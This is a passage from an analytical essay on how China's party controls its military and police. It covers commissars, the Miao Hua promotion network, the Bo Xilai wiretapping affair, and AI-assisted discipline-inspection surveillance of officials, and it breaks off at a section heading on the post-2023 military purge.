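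Soviet-style control therefore seems to work even without a shared revolutionary past. But the Soviet Union exported commissars along with party cells, secret-police informers and sometimes its own troops, so we cannot tell from Casey's result how much the commissars contributed.

In *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, Matthews (2022) examines political officers separately, using dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. He finds that they are very good at preventing coup attempts but not much use once an attempt has begun. Political officers live among the troops and hear what they are saying, but they are scattered across many units and have no force of their own. By contrast, De Bruin's research showed that rival armed forces help to defeat coups but do not clearly deter them. Mozambique's ruling party survived a coup attempt in 1975, introduced political officers in 1978 and then went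 more than forty years without another attempt, despite a long civil war.

One exception is Ethiopia, whose army had Soviet-style commissars. In May 1989 a large group of its generals tried to overthrow Mengistu Haile Mariam while he was on his way to East Germany, but loyal troops put the revolt down.

Casey and Matthews both study regime survival and the coups that threaten it. Neither would detect a general who captured the army by filling the high command with his friends, without deploying troops. Commissars would also be badly placed to stop him, because they send their warnings up the political chain of command and he might be the person who receives them.

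### How a personnel chief could build a faction

Xu Caihou held that position for about a decade, first as head of the General Political Department (since renamed the Political Work Department) and later as CMC vice-chairman for political affairs. Brookings estimates that he oversaw nearly every promotion to general in that time and describes the result as an army within the army. The department could also choose whose corruption to investigate. Xi had Xu investigated in 2014, after Xu had retired, and then broke up the department's powers. Since the reforms that began in 2015, military discipline inspectors, prosecutors and courts have reported to the CMC chairman through two separate commissions, but the department kept control of personnel.

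A hypothetical example shows how much that control matters. Suppose 20 of every 100 major generals belong to a network, and the personnel chief makes each member twice as likely as an outsider to be promoted. Members will then win one promotion to lieutenant general for every two that outsiders win (20 × 2 against 80 × 1), which gives them a third of the places at that rank. If he does the same again, they will fill half the places at the rank of full general. Most of the officers promoted in the first round are still outsiders, so an observer who checked that list would see nothing odd.

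The method takes years. Zhang Chunqiao of the Gang of Four had headed the same department for less than two years when Hua's side arrested him, and the commanders still owed their careers to other people.

### The case of Miao Hua

Admiral Miao Hua took over the Political Work Department in about September 2017 and ran it for seven years. He had joined the 31st Group Army as a soldier in 1969 and stayed until 2005. That unit was based in Fujian, where Xi spent much of his early career. In 2014, as Xi's purge of Xu's associates opened up posts, Miao moved from a fairly obscure job in the northwest to become the navy's political commissar.

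On November 28, 2024, the defence ministry announced that Miao was suspended and under investigation for "serious violations of discipline". He lost his seat on the CMC in June 2025. On October 17, 2025, the ministry announced the expulsion of Miao and eight other senior officers from the party and the army. The nine, listed in *Nine senior PLA officials expelled from CPC* (Jiang, 2025), include He Weidong, the CMC vice-chairman who oversaw personnel, and He Hongjun, Miao's deputy. The ministry accused all nine of serious duty-related crimes involving "especially large" sums (translated by Andrew Erickson, 2025). By August 2026 the authorities had not published a verdict on Miao or the amount of money involved, according to *解放軍反腐越燒越大！苗華遭查後 47名上將接連落馬或失蹤* (陳, 2026).

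Tang (2025) argues in *Cronyism and Failed Promotions* that the nine formed an improper network around Miao and He Weidong. Seven had served in the area of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, and several of those had spent long periods in the old 31st Group Army. The other two had worked directly under Miao. Six of the nine rose from major general to full general while Miao oversaw promotions. Four of the nine were career political officers and five were career commanders. If they were a faction, it crossed the divide between commanders and political officers that dual command relies on, much as Odom would have expected.

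But the promotions are weaker evidence than they look, because Miao managed personnel for seven years and nearly everyone who became a general in that period did so under him, including officers nobody has accused of anything. To show favouritism, an investigator would have to compare the officers who were promoted with the candidates who were passed over, and no outsider has those lists. There were also good reasons to promote officers who knew the Taiwan front. The Brookings essay cites Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military, who found that veterans of the 31st Group Army were not overrepresented in the high command during Xi's first two terms. And since Xi had worked in the same region, some of Miao's supposed protégés may have been Xi's.

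The best evidence for a network is a prediction that Brookings made soon after Miao's suspension. It considered the evidence of a faction scant at the time, but it named three officers who had overlapped with him in the 31st Group Army and whose fall would point to one. Two of them, He Weidong and the Eastern Theatre commander Lin Xiangyang, were among the nine. A prediction is better evidence than a pattern found afterwards, but the purge was so broad that China had only six active full generals by July 2026, so almost any short list of senior names would have done fairly well. The dismissals also show only that Xi distrusted the two men, and he could have been wrong.

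The official charges are not conclusive. The party accused the Gang of Four of preparing a coup, but later research found no evidence of one. A corruption charge is also easier to defend in public than an admission that the leader fears his generals. Miao may only have sold promotions, but that would still have created ties, because a general who has bought his rank shares a secret with the man who sold it. Nothing published so far suggests that Miao planned to use such ties against Xi.

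### Did the system correct itself?

Miao's fall also gives defenders of party control a strong argument. If he had a network, it did not protect him. No unit is known to have resisted, and the officers he had promoted were removed one after another. Patronage seems to secure loyalty only while the patron is winning, as Singh's account of coups would predict.

The party then tried to repair the department's methods, and in July 2025 the CMC issued new rules for political officers. It did not publish the full text, but Tang's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* (2025) reconstructs much of it from army newspaper articles. Tang concludes that the rules treat personal ties, rather than stolen money, as the main problem and focus the reform on fair promotion. He expects them to improve the system without ending corruption in promotions.

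The department's record gives less reason for hope. Miao's predecessor, Zhang Yang, killed himself in November 2017 while under investigation, and the party expelled him after his death (Darbey, 2025). Three of the four men who led the department between 2002 and 2024 were purged in corruption cases. Each purge left the department's next leader with much the same power over careers. Outsiders don't know who first reported Miao. But if he did build a network, it grew for years under the watch of thousands of political officers whose careers depended on his department.

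Xi corrected the system by removing Miao, which he could do because the CMC and its investigators answer to him. His civilian colleagues had no comparable means. Li points out that no officer has sat on the Politburo Standing Committee since 1997, which leaves its other members with few chances to make allies among the generals. The new rules for political officers require loyalty to the party centre, which Tang takes to mean Xi personally. Whether commissars prevent factional capture matters little to the rest of the Standing Committee, because the commissars already serve Xi against them.

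### Commissars in an army that uses AI

Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served as a military attaché in China, expects dual command to work badly with AI. In his article in *Defense Dossier* (Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024), he writes that Chinese commanders already hesitate to act before their commissars approve. AI systems that find targets and propose strikes are most useful when someone low in the chain of command can act on their output immediately. Waiting for a committee to meet and vote would lose much of that advantage.

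Wortzel may overstate the delay, since a commander can already act alone in an emergency. A committee could also approve limits in advance, such as an area and a list of permitted targets, and leave the timing to the machine. T2COM reports that the army is looking at AI to speed up its own decision-making. The greater political risk is that leaders will respond by bypassing the chain of command. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) describes a study by RAND, a US research institute, of whether the army will let lower commanders decide more for themselves. The researchers think that leaders who prefer to keep tight control may make more use of "skip echelon", which means sending orders directly to lower units. This would keep control at the top but cut out the commanders and commissars in between, who might have questioned a renegade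 order.

Software could take over much of what political officers do in peacetime. A program could review officers' study records, messages, travel and spending, flag signs of disloyalty and rank candidates for promotion. Unlike the human commissars Li describes, it would not cover up for a commander to protect its own career. It could also make favouritism easier to detect, provided someone outside the personnel department could compare its rankings with actual promotions.

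The same program would make capture easier for whoever set its criteria. If Miao favoured his old comrades, he had to do it one file at a time, with help from deputies who might have talked. With a ranking program, he could have added points for experience on the Taiwan front. This would have favoured the 31st Group Army in every promotion round, and he could have defended it as preparation for war. An auditor would have found a reasonable rule applied equally to everyone.

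A commissar's role is less clear in a unit of armed drones or robots. Machines need no political lessons or morale building. The commissar also loses the soldiers' gossip that makes political officers good at detecting plots. He could still watch the technicians closely, since there would be few of them. But a plot that needs only three technicians gives him far fewer chances to hear about it than one that needs a battalion's officers.

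A political commissar would matter again if his unit's autonomous weapons could not accept new instructions without his approval. Those instructions would cover where the weapons may operate, what they may attack, whose orders they follow and any change to their software. To use that power well, he would have to understand what he was approving, and a career in political education would not teach him to read code. If he relied on the unit's engineers to explain an update, his approval would add little to theirs. And if the Political Work Department chose the commissars who gave these approvals, a future director like Miao Hua could place his own men in the most important units, with a veto over the weapons' instructions.

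## What did the Chongqing crisis of 2012 reveal about control of the police?

A faction can use the police as well as the army. In most of China the police answer to both the local party secretary and the public security ministry in Beijing, so an ambitious secretary can use their officers, files and listening equipment. Bo Xilai was party secretary of Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of about 30 million people. He and his police chief, Wang Lijun, apparently used the city's police to eavesdrop on visiting national leaders. The two men then fell out, and many observers called the crisis that followed the most serious in Chinese politics since 1989.

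### From a hotel room to the US consulate

Bo was a "princeling", the son of a revolutionary leader. He joined the Politburo in 2007, and the party sent him to Chongqing the same year. Fewsmith, in *Bo Xilai and Reform*, explains that a few serving and retired leaders normally chose who would join the Politburo Standing Committee, and that candidates were expected to keep quiet. Deng Xiaoping had chosen the previous two general secretaries, but by 2012 nobody had his authority. Bo, who was 63 and had one last chance of promotion, seems to have decided he could campaign in public. He attacked organized crime, built housing and had residents sing revolutionary songs.

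The crime campaign depended on Wang, who had worked under Bo in the northeast. In November 2011 Neil Heywood, a British consultant who had done business with Bo's family, died in a Chongqing hotel room. Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, later confessed to murdering him. China Daily's *Wang Lijun sentenced to 15 years in jail* (2012) gives the court's account of what the police did. Gu told Wang that she had poisoned Heywood, and Wang kept a recording of the conversation. He gave the case to an officer close to Gu, who concluded that Heywood had drunk too much. When Wang and Gu began to quarrel, he told his staff to collect the evidence again and keep it safe.

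On January 28, 2012, Wang told Bo that an investigation had implicated members of Bo's family. Within days Bo had removed Wang from control of the police, and investigators were questioning Wang's aides. On February 6 Wang escaped the people following him. According to South China Morning Post's *The rise and fall of Chongqing police chief Wang Lijun*, he dressed as an old woman and left his phone in a hospital to mislead them. He drove to the US consulate in Chengdu, asked for asylum, and left 33 hours later after talks with Chongqing's mayor. Officers of the Ministry of State Security, which answers to the central government, escorted him to Beijing.

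Bo defended his record at a press conference on March 9. On March 14 Premier Wen Jiabao publicly told Chongqing's leaders to draw lessons from the Wang affair, and the next day the party dismissed Bo as the city's secretary. The party suspended him from the Politburo on April 10, and he is now serving a life sentence for corruption and other offences.

Miller's *The Bo Xilai Affair in Central Leadership Politics* compares Bo's removal with those of the party chiefs of Beijing in 1995 and Shanghai in 2006. In each case investigators started with a subordinate, and the purge rid the top leaders of an irritant at an important moment. The comparison is convincing on procedure, but neither earlier case began with a police chief who took his evidence to a foreign government.

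### The coup rumours of March

On March 19, four days after Bo's dismissal, Chinese microblogs filled with reports of a coup in Beijing, tanks in the streets and shots near the leadership compound. In the usual version, Zhou Yongkang had tried to overthrow Wen and the general secretary, Hu Jintao. Zhou ran domestic security from the Politburo Standing Committee and was supposedly Bo's patron.

No evidence has confirmed these rumours. The BBC's *Damaging coup rumours ricochet across China* found that some of the photographs of tanks seemed to come from old parade rehearsals, and others from different cities. By Miller's count, Zhou appeared in public on ten days between March 15 and 30, compared with six in all of February, although foreign media reported that he had disappeared.

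Mulvenon, in *The Bo Xilai Affair and the PLA*, similarly checked reports about Bo's supposed military allies. General Liu Yuan, reported by a Hong Kong newspaper to be under house arrest, was keeping a full schedule that included a visit to an army kindergarten. Another general who was said to be missing was leading a delegation to Finland and Hungary.

Both scholars relied on Chinese state media, which had every reason to present a united leadership. Their evidence disproves the stories of disappearances, but it cannot rule out a plot that never got beyond talk. Bo had friends in the army. Soon after Wang's flight, Bo visited the museum of an army group that his father had founded, and some observers took this as a warning to Beijing. He still fell from power, and no unit seems to have moved on his behalf.

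### How a city came to tap the general secretary

In August 2011 Ma Wen, the minister of supervision, telephoned Hu on a high-security landline from the state guesthouse in Chongqing, and special devices detected that someone was listening. *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson, 2012), a New York Times report from that April, traced the tap to Bo's officials. Nearly a dozen people with party ties anonymously confirmed the wiretapping to the reporters. One analyst said that Bo had tried to tap almost every senior leader who visited, including Zhou, to learn what they thought of him. That claim is weaker, since the analyst heard it from a colonel over dinner.

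The court that convicted Wang confirmed part of this account. It found that between January 2010 and February 2012 his bureau had used "technical investigation measures" against many people without legal approval. That period includes Ma's call to Hu, but the court did not name the targets. A senior official at a government media outlet had already predicted to Ansfield and Johnson that the party would keep the tapping of its leaders out of the public case. The court's finding firmly establishes the illegal surveillance. The tapping of Hu is probable, though the people who described it spoke while the party was building its case against Bo.

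Wang had set up the system with state money, ostensibly to fight crime and keep order. It covered telephones and the internet, and the experts who advised the city included the designer of China's national internet censorship system. Police forces across the country were buying similar equipment, so the purchases gave Beijing no reason for alarm. Businessmen whom the police were pursuing wrote notes to each other and took the batteries out of their phones. A defence lawyer from Beijing telephoned a client's wife to arrange a hospital visit later that day, and found Chongqing police waiting for him about 1,400 kilometres from their own city.

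The police needed no new technology to turn such a system on national leaders. A minister who visits Chongqing sleeps in a guesthouse that the city controls and makes calls over lines that run through the city, the same lines that carry gangsters' calls. The main obstacle was the requirement for legal approval, and in Chongqing the officials who might have enforced it were part of the campaign. Bo said in his defence at his press conference that the police, the prosecutors, the courts and the party's discipline inspectors had all worked on the campaign together. This also explains why nobody in the city was in a position to ask the police whom they were listening to.

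Beijing learned of the tap on Hu because it had detection equipment that Chongqing did not control. Complaints to Beijing worked less well. Before he fled, Wang twice reported to the central discipline commission, once anonymously and once under his own name, that Bo was having central leaders wiretapped, and the commission declined to investigate. It may have had good reason to distrust a complaint from the man who ran the wiretaps. By early 2012 the commission did have as many as four teams in Chongqing, two of them undercover, but at least one line of inquiry concerned Wang's part in a bribery case.

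The surveillance also endangered Bo. According to Ansfield and Johnson's sources, his relationship with Wang broke down when he found out that Wang had tapped him and his wife as well. Bo could dismiss Wang as police chief, but Wang would still have the information he had collected. Beria's colleagues had feared his files for much the same reason in 1953, but they kept him in a bunker, whereas Wang was able to reach a consulate. The larger data systems that China now uses to watch its officials have the same weakness wherever the person who runs them can also choose the targets.

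### Zhou Yongkang and the charge of conspiracy

Zhou headed the party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which coordinates the police, the courts and the security services. He stayed in office until the party congress of November 2012, when he retired because of his age. In July 2014 the party announced that it was investigating him for "serious violations of discipline", and in December the Politburo expelled him. A court in Tianjin tried him in secret the following May. Chinascope's *Zhou Yongkang Sentenced to Life in Prison*, citing the state news agency, reports that he received life imprisonment for taking bribes, seven years for abuse of power and four for disclosing state secrets. He did not appeal. Hong Kong Free Press' *Former security chief Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life for corruption* (2015) calls him the highest-ranking official convicted since the Gang of Four.

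Prosecutors never charged him with plotting to take power. Other officials and the press made that accusation, in increasingly serious terms. In January 2015 China Daily repeated a magazine article's claim that Zhou and Bo had formed a "clique" and vowed to "play a big game". In March the Supreme People's Court accused them of "non-organizational" political activities. In October 2016 Xi told party leaders in a speech that Zhou, Bo and three others had engaged in "political conspiracy activities", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's President Xi Jinping Hits Out at 'Political Conspiracies' in Keynote Speech*. The others were the former generals Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, and Ling Jihua, who had run the party's General Office under Hu. A year later Liu Shiyu, the head of China's securities regulator, accused several fallen leaders, including Zhou and Bo, of conspiring to usurp the party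 leadership, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President Xi Jinping 'Foiled Coup Plot' to Seize Control*.

The accusation is worth taking seriously, partly because Xi made it to party leaders, some of whom had served with the accused and could judge it. Between them, the five had supervised the police, the army's promotions and the office responsible for the leaders' bodyguards, so they had held most of the posts that plotters would need. A secret trial could also have kept evidence of a plot from the public.

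But a new leader who wanted to control the police, the army and the General Office would have had to break the same five men's networks whether or not they were plotting. The party has not published a date or plan for the alleged plot, or named any unit that was supposed to take part. Its leaders also used much the same language about Sun Zhengcai, a later party secretary of Chongqing, when he fell from power in 2017. Lowy Institute's *Zhou Yongkang case won't shake China's foundations* quotes the journalist John Garnaut, who argues that a thorough purge gives the party an internal enemy to rally against.

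The best evidence against a coup attempt in March 2012 is that Zhou stayed in charge of domestic security for another eight months. Hu would hardly have allowed that if he had just defeated an armed plot by Zhou. Hu might have delayed to avoid a scandal before the congress, but Khrushchev's colleagues did not wait after they decided that Beria was dangerous, and neither did Hua Guofeng in 1976. If Bo really did tap Zhou's phone, that would also be odd behavior for a fellow conspirator, though he might well have done so if he was unsure of Zhou's support.

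Most likely, Zhou and Bo had an alliance to get Bo onto the Standing Committee, perhaps as Zhou's successor, and Xi's side later described it as a conspiracy. The party's ban on factional activity made it easy to describe it that way. On this reading, both men broke party rules to seek promotion within the leadership, not to overthrow it by force.

### What Beijing changed

From 2002 to 2012 the head of the political-legal commission had a seat on the Standing Committee. In November 2012 the party cut the Standing Committee from nine members to seven, and Zhou's successor, Meng Jianzhu, sat only on the wider Politburo. South China Morning Post's *China downgrades powerful domestic security chief position* attributed the change to fears that the post had become too powerful. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* attributes it to Xi's wish to build his own authority and limit that of other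 leaders. The two motives are compatible. Xi cannot have acted alone, because reports of the plan appeared in August 2012, when Hu was still general secretary. A political scientist in Shanghai thought that Hu and Xi had agreed on it.

The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that guards important buildings and puts down riots. Until the end of 2017 it answered to both the Central Military Commission and the State Council, China's cabinet, and local governments could call on its units. Since January 1, 2018, the commission has had sole command. Viola Zhou, in *Why China’s armed police will now only take orders from Xi*, reports that observers thought the change was meant to stop local authorities from using the force against the leadership in Beijing. But Wuthnow (2022), in *Who Commands the Gun?*, found that officials down to the prefecture level, the tier below the province, can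 still take command in some circumstances, such as unrest or a natural disaster. He also warns that centralization could slow the response to emergencies.

Since these changes, no member of the Standing Committee other than the general secretary can use the rank that Zhou had to build a following in the police, and a provincial secretary who wants armed units for his own purposes needs an emergency to justify them. The changes would not have prevented the wiretapping, because Wang's bureau was part of the ordinary city police, which the reform of the armed police left under local party committees.

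The 2018 changes also removed some protection against a seizure of power at the centre. Before then, a general who wanted to use the army in Beijing had to consider how the armed police would respond, since they also took orders from the cabinet. Now the chairman of the Central Military Commission commands both the army and the armed police. This makes Xi safer as long as he gives the orders himself. If someone else gained control of the commission's orders, he would command both forces, and the premier and the police minister would have no troops of their own to send against him.

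## Can big-data surveillance of officials expose plots without arming a faction?

Wang Lijun's wiretaps in Chongqing were illegal, but the party can lawfully watch its officials through *discipline inspection*, its system for investigating and punishing members. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) heads the system, and provinces, cities and counties have their own commissions. Since 2018 these have shared staff with state supervisory commissions, which can also investigate public employees who don't belong to the party.

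Inspectors look for disloyalty as well as graft. In a People's Daily article of July 2026, the CCDI told them to remove "two-faced" people with divided loyalties and to deal with political dangers early. Inspectors increasingly use software that searches officials' financial and family records. Such searches might expose a plot against the leader, but a faction could also use them to find out which of its rivals it can have arrested.

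### From a tip to a prison sentence

A case starts with a lead, such as a complaint, a finding by a visiting inspection team or a computer alert. Inspectors check it quietly, and if the evidence supports it, they ask the responsible party leaders for permission to open a case. They can then place the suspect in *liuzhi*, a form of detention that can last six months or longer without access to a lawyer. Another office in the commission reviews the evidence, and the party decides on a penalty, from a warning to expulsion. If inspectors suspect a crime, they pass the case to prosecutors.

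Detention matters most in a power struggle because it separates an official from his phone, staff and guards months before any court hears the charge. Inspectors can order it without a judge's permission.

The commissions opened 1.012 million cases in 2025 and punished 983,000 people, both records, according to Chinascope's *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025*. Cao (2026) reports in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* that they punished 889,000 the year before. In the first nine months of 2026, the commissions received 3.5 million petitions and complaints, dealt with 2.1 million leads, opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people, according to the CCDI's notice of October 27, 2026.

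Very few of these people could threaten a leader. Only 105 of the 680,000 held provincial or ministerial rank or higher, and more than two-thirds were villagers, company employees and others outside the official ranks. Most outcomes were also mild. Inspectors dealt with somebody 1.385 million times in those nine months. Half of these cases ended with criticism or a warning talk, and about 4 percent fell into the most severe of the party's four categories, which covers serious violations and suspected crimes.

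### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and party discipline bodies developed an early system for monitoring officials, which its researchers called Zero Trust. Chen described it in 2019 in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system had access to more than 150 protected government databases. Discipline officials trained it by spending many hours marking suspicious items in old records. It then mapped each official's relatives and friends and checked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in any of their names. It estimated how likely each event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the likelihood passed a set threshold. A superior could then speak to the official before he got into worse trouble.

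Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor penalty. Its designers limited the trial to 30 counties and cities in poor regions far from the centres of power, to avoid provoking powerful officials. The system still met resistance, and Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, had switched it off.

The headline of Chen's article suggests that the system ran into trouble because it was too efficient. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from researchers explaining why their own project was in trouble, and none of the local governments answered Chen's questions. The system also caught a modest number of people, equal to about 0.6 percent of the 1.4 million the party had disciplined since 2012, while covering about 1 percent of the country.

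Officials also had more ordinary reasons to drop it. A discipline official in Xiushui county said nobody handed over data willingly. Other officials pointed out that no law allowed a machine to read protected databases. The software also explained its conclusions poorly, so inspectors had to work out for themselves what a suspect had done wrong.

### The platforms of 2025 and 2026

Later systems have had stronger support from the top. In January 2026, the CCDI's annual meeting called for a digital system of discipline inspection (Yang 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, already had one of the largest platforms, with 153 connected systems, 6.4 billion records of official actions and more than 2,900 models, according to *用AI查贪官*, a commentary on the Phoenix news site (马江博说趋势 2026). The province's inspectors had studied over 1,000 past cases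 and turned the methods they found into some 300 rules.

Many of the rules compare records that look innocent separately. A village official in Ningbo drew a government allowance while claiming more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) in unemployment benefit from another department. In the city of Jiangshan, software rechecked the tender for a lighting project and flagged one of the 26 bidders for an unusually high score. Investigators followed the alert to Feng Jiang, an official at a state asset office, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in November 2025.

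By August 2025 the Zhejiang platform had produced 198,000 red alerts. The party's discipline newspaper reported that 73 percent of them proved correct, though only 59,000 became leads for inspectors. Other places have had much poorer results. According to a Chinese survey of these tools translated by Cowhig (2026), 43 models in the city of Jingmen flagged over 3,900 suspicious entries and yielded 85 leads.

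Developers are adding more kinds of records. An essay from Renmin University's school of discipline inspection, *以数智技术助力加强权力监督* (2026), describes joining officials' integrity files to financial transactions, company credit records and court rulings. An academic whom Yang quotes wants platforms that also trace shareholdings and family ties. Bank, property and procurement records are good for finding graft, but they may miss a plot that needs no money, such as the arrest of the Gang of Four by Hua Guofeng's group. Travel and telephone records would be more useful against a plot, because plotters have to talk to each other. By 2019, according to Chen, the police in Guizhou province had a system that tracked every officer's movements.

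Inspectors still use language models as supporting tools. Stefanie Kam (2025) of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes how inspectors in the city of Suihua used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find old-age subsidies still going to three dead people. Southeast University has built a model, Qingjian, to help inspectors at each stage of a case, from sorting petitions to the final review. But most alerts still come from rules that people wrote, and in June 2026 the CCDI said it would develop its own language model "prudently".

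Chongqing now has a system that comes closer to measuring politics. *科技赋能政治监督* (薛鹏 2026), an article from the discipline newspaper, describes software that monitors the "political ecology" of 255 party committees. The city's discipline commission runs it under the leadership of the municipal party committee. Twenty-seven offices supply data, including inspection findings and records of whom each committee promoted. The software combines the data into an index with set weights and grades its warnings by risk. It had issued 323 warnings by August 2026.

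In Chongqing, the committee under suspicion receives the warning at the same time as the departments that supervise it. This makes sense if the aim is to get a badly run state company to reform, but it would tip off plotters. A system for finding plots would have to send its alerts to very few people, who would know something the rest of the leadership did not.

### Ten plotters among five thousand officials

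Any system that scores people needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any threshold an authoritarian ruler chooses carries a danger. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a grievance, while a high one misses real threats. They call this the *calibration dilemma* and expect governments to swing between the two errors. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, which local officials enforced harshly for nearly three years until Beijing abruptly relaxed it after protests in late 2022.

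False positives are the biggest problem when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch about ten of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people.

A search of the elite has better odds. Suppose a country has 5,000 senior officials, 10 of them are plotting, and a test is right 99 percent of the time for plotters and loyal officials alike. It will flag about 10 plotters and about 50 loyal officials, or 1 percent of the other 4,990. The last row of the table shows the results of an equally accurate test for rule-breaking among the same officials, assuming 4,000 of them have broken some rule.

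| Search | People scanned | Real targets | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats among citizens | 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Plotters among senior officials | 5,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Rule-breakers among senior officials | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,960 | 10 | 99.7% |

Investigators could look into 60 officials, since in 2025 they opened cases against 181 people whom the party's central personnel department manages directly (Yang 2026, *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*). But each false alarm is more dangerous than it would be among ordinary citizens, who can do little if the police wrongly suspect them. A wrongly suspected general has troops, and the suspicion gives him a new reason to plot.

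A stricter threshold might catch 7 of the 10 plotters and wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 of the others. The leader would offend only five loyal officials, but three plotters would remain, and one of them might be the head of his guards. Repeating the original test every month would create many more enemies. If its errors were independent from month to month, about 570 loyal officials would come under suspicion at least once in a year. The actual number would probably be lower, because the test would keep flagging the same people for their odd habits or unpopular friends.

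A test that makes fewer errors does change this arithmetic, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can. Advanced AI could read everything that 5,000 people write much more closely than older software could. The harder problem is the lack of examples. Zhejiang had more than 1,000 corruption cases to learn from. China has had only a handful of known plots among its top leaders since 1949, and historians dispute several of them, so nobody could show that a plot detector was right 99 percent of the time.

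### Hiding from the system

Records of who meets whom are less useful against a palace coup, because most of the plotters already have reason to meet for work. Brezhnev and the head of the KGB could meet whenever they liked in 1964, and Ye Jianying and Hua Guofeng sat on the same Politburo. These records are much more likely to expose a colonel who visits a provincial governor than a plot among the leader's closest colleagues.

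Plotters can also leave their phones at home or speak in code. Once people know which signals the authorities watch, they stop giving them, and the software keeps searching for outdated patterns. Officials hide money in similar ways. Yang reports that Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, kept more than 83 percent of his illicit gains abroad through associates. Investigators used data analysis to reconstruct his network, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. His case fits Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that AI is much better at learning about a known suspect than at identifying an unknown one.

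Officials can falsify records. Zero Trust compared sources to catch this, and could check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it had received money for. But few independent sources exist for a private conversation between two ministers. The people who supply the data also have reasons to distort it, as officers do in the army's reporting. Local officials may suppress alerts if Beijing demands stability and inflate them if it demands vigilance.

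Some tools go unused. 王乐航 and 李红权 (2026) find in *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径* that digital rules often clash with how discipline offices work, so the technology has little effect.

### Who chooses the targets?

Surveillance can protect a leader even if it detects very little. A general who believes the leader's computers can see whom he visits may never approach a first colleague about a plot. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this exaggerated fear the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They warn that the bluff also hides discontent from the leader and stops working once people see the system fail. It may last longer among officials than among citizens, since an official who tests it and is caught loses everything.

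Central control of the data would also weaken local bosses. A provincial party secretary could no longer switch off an inconvenient system, as counties in Hunan did, and Beijing might notice if he was building a following in the police. For now, however, the platforms belong to provinces and cities, which share models and rules but have no single national system for handling cases. Software like Chongqing's lets a local party secretary watch the officials below him more closely, and it is unclear how much of what he sees Beijing can see too.

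Xiong defends Zhejiang's system in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* by arguing that it constrains officials and leaves ordinary citizens alone. This is a fair reply to people who see AI surveillance only as a way to repress the public. But the watched officials include people who might restrain the leader, and whoever runs the searches gains power over them.

The last row of the table shows why. Nobody knows what share of Chinese officials have broken a rule, but the rules cover gifts, travel, relatives' businesses and loyalty to the party line, so 80 percent is not an absurd guess. At that rate, a search for offences would produce nearly 4,000 suspects who had really broken a rule. No commission could detain them all, so somebody would have to choose whom to detain. A faction could pick 40 rivals from the list and spare its friends without fabricating evidence.

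Rule-breaking among officials also hides the plot detector's mistakes. Of the 50 loyal officials it wrongly flagged, about 40 would have committed some offence. Investigators would find the offences, courts would convict the officials of corruption, and the leader would conclude that the detector worked and see no reason to raise its threshold.

Officials have already abused data systems. In 2022, when people in Henan province tried to travel to protest against banks that had frozen their savings, local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their covid health codes red. In 1957 Khrushchev's side apparently made the same kind of selection on paper, with execution lists.

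A Chinese discipline chief could not use the system quite so freely. He needs permission from the top leadership to open a case against a senior official, and under Xi that effectively means Xi's permission. But he has considerable influence over which files Xi sees. If the chief brings Xi true evidence against his rivals and none against his friends, Xi may approve every case and still be carrying out the chief's purge. The chief could also withhold a file from Xi and let the official it concerns know he has it.

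Central surveillance probably makes plotting harder for most of the elite, mainly by frightening them. But it makes plotting easier for the few people who control the searches, because they can see who is vulnerable and remove their own names from the results.

### Who watches the inspectors?

The inspectors mostly police themselves. In 2025 the commissions received more than 40,200 reports about their own staff, opened 4,119 cases and penalized 3,763 people, four of them of provincial or ministerial rank, according to Yang (2026). They sent 234 to the judicial authorities. Inspectors are therefore not completely immune, but one who buries an alert to please his superior has little to fear from an internal investigation that the same superior controls.

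Successful inspectors can also rise to much more powerful posts. Zhang Shengmin, who ran discipline inspection in the armed forces, became a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in October 2025.

One remedy would be to record every search in a permanent log that the inspectors could not edit. The log would show whom they had looked up, but anyone who read it would learn which leaders were under suspicion. If the party's General Office kept the log, for example, the official who oversees the leaders' bodyguards would also have this information.

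A log would also not reveal the searches that inspectors chose not to run. To catch those, a second agency would need its own copy of the data and the right to run any search itself. The leader could then compare the two sets of results and ask why a name was missing from one. But two agencies would now hold compromising files on everyone around him, and probably on his own family.

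## Why has China purged its military leadership since 2023?

Since mid-2023, Xi Jinping has used the army's discipline inspectors to remove most of its top commanders. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) calls this China's biggest military purge in half a century. The Central Military Commission (CMC) had seven members in 2022. By October 2026, only Xi and the general who had led the investigations were still active.

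### From the Rocket Force to the top general

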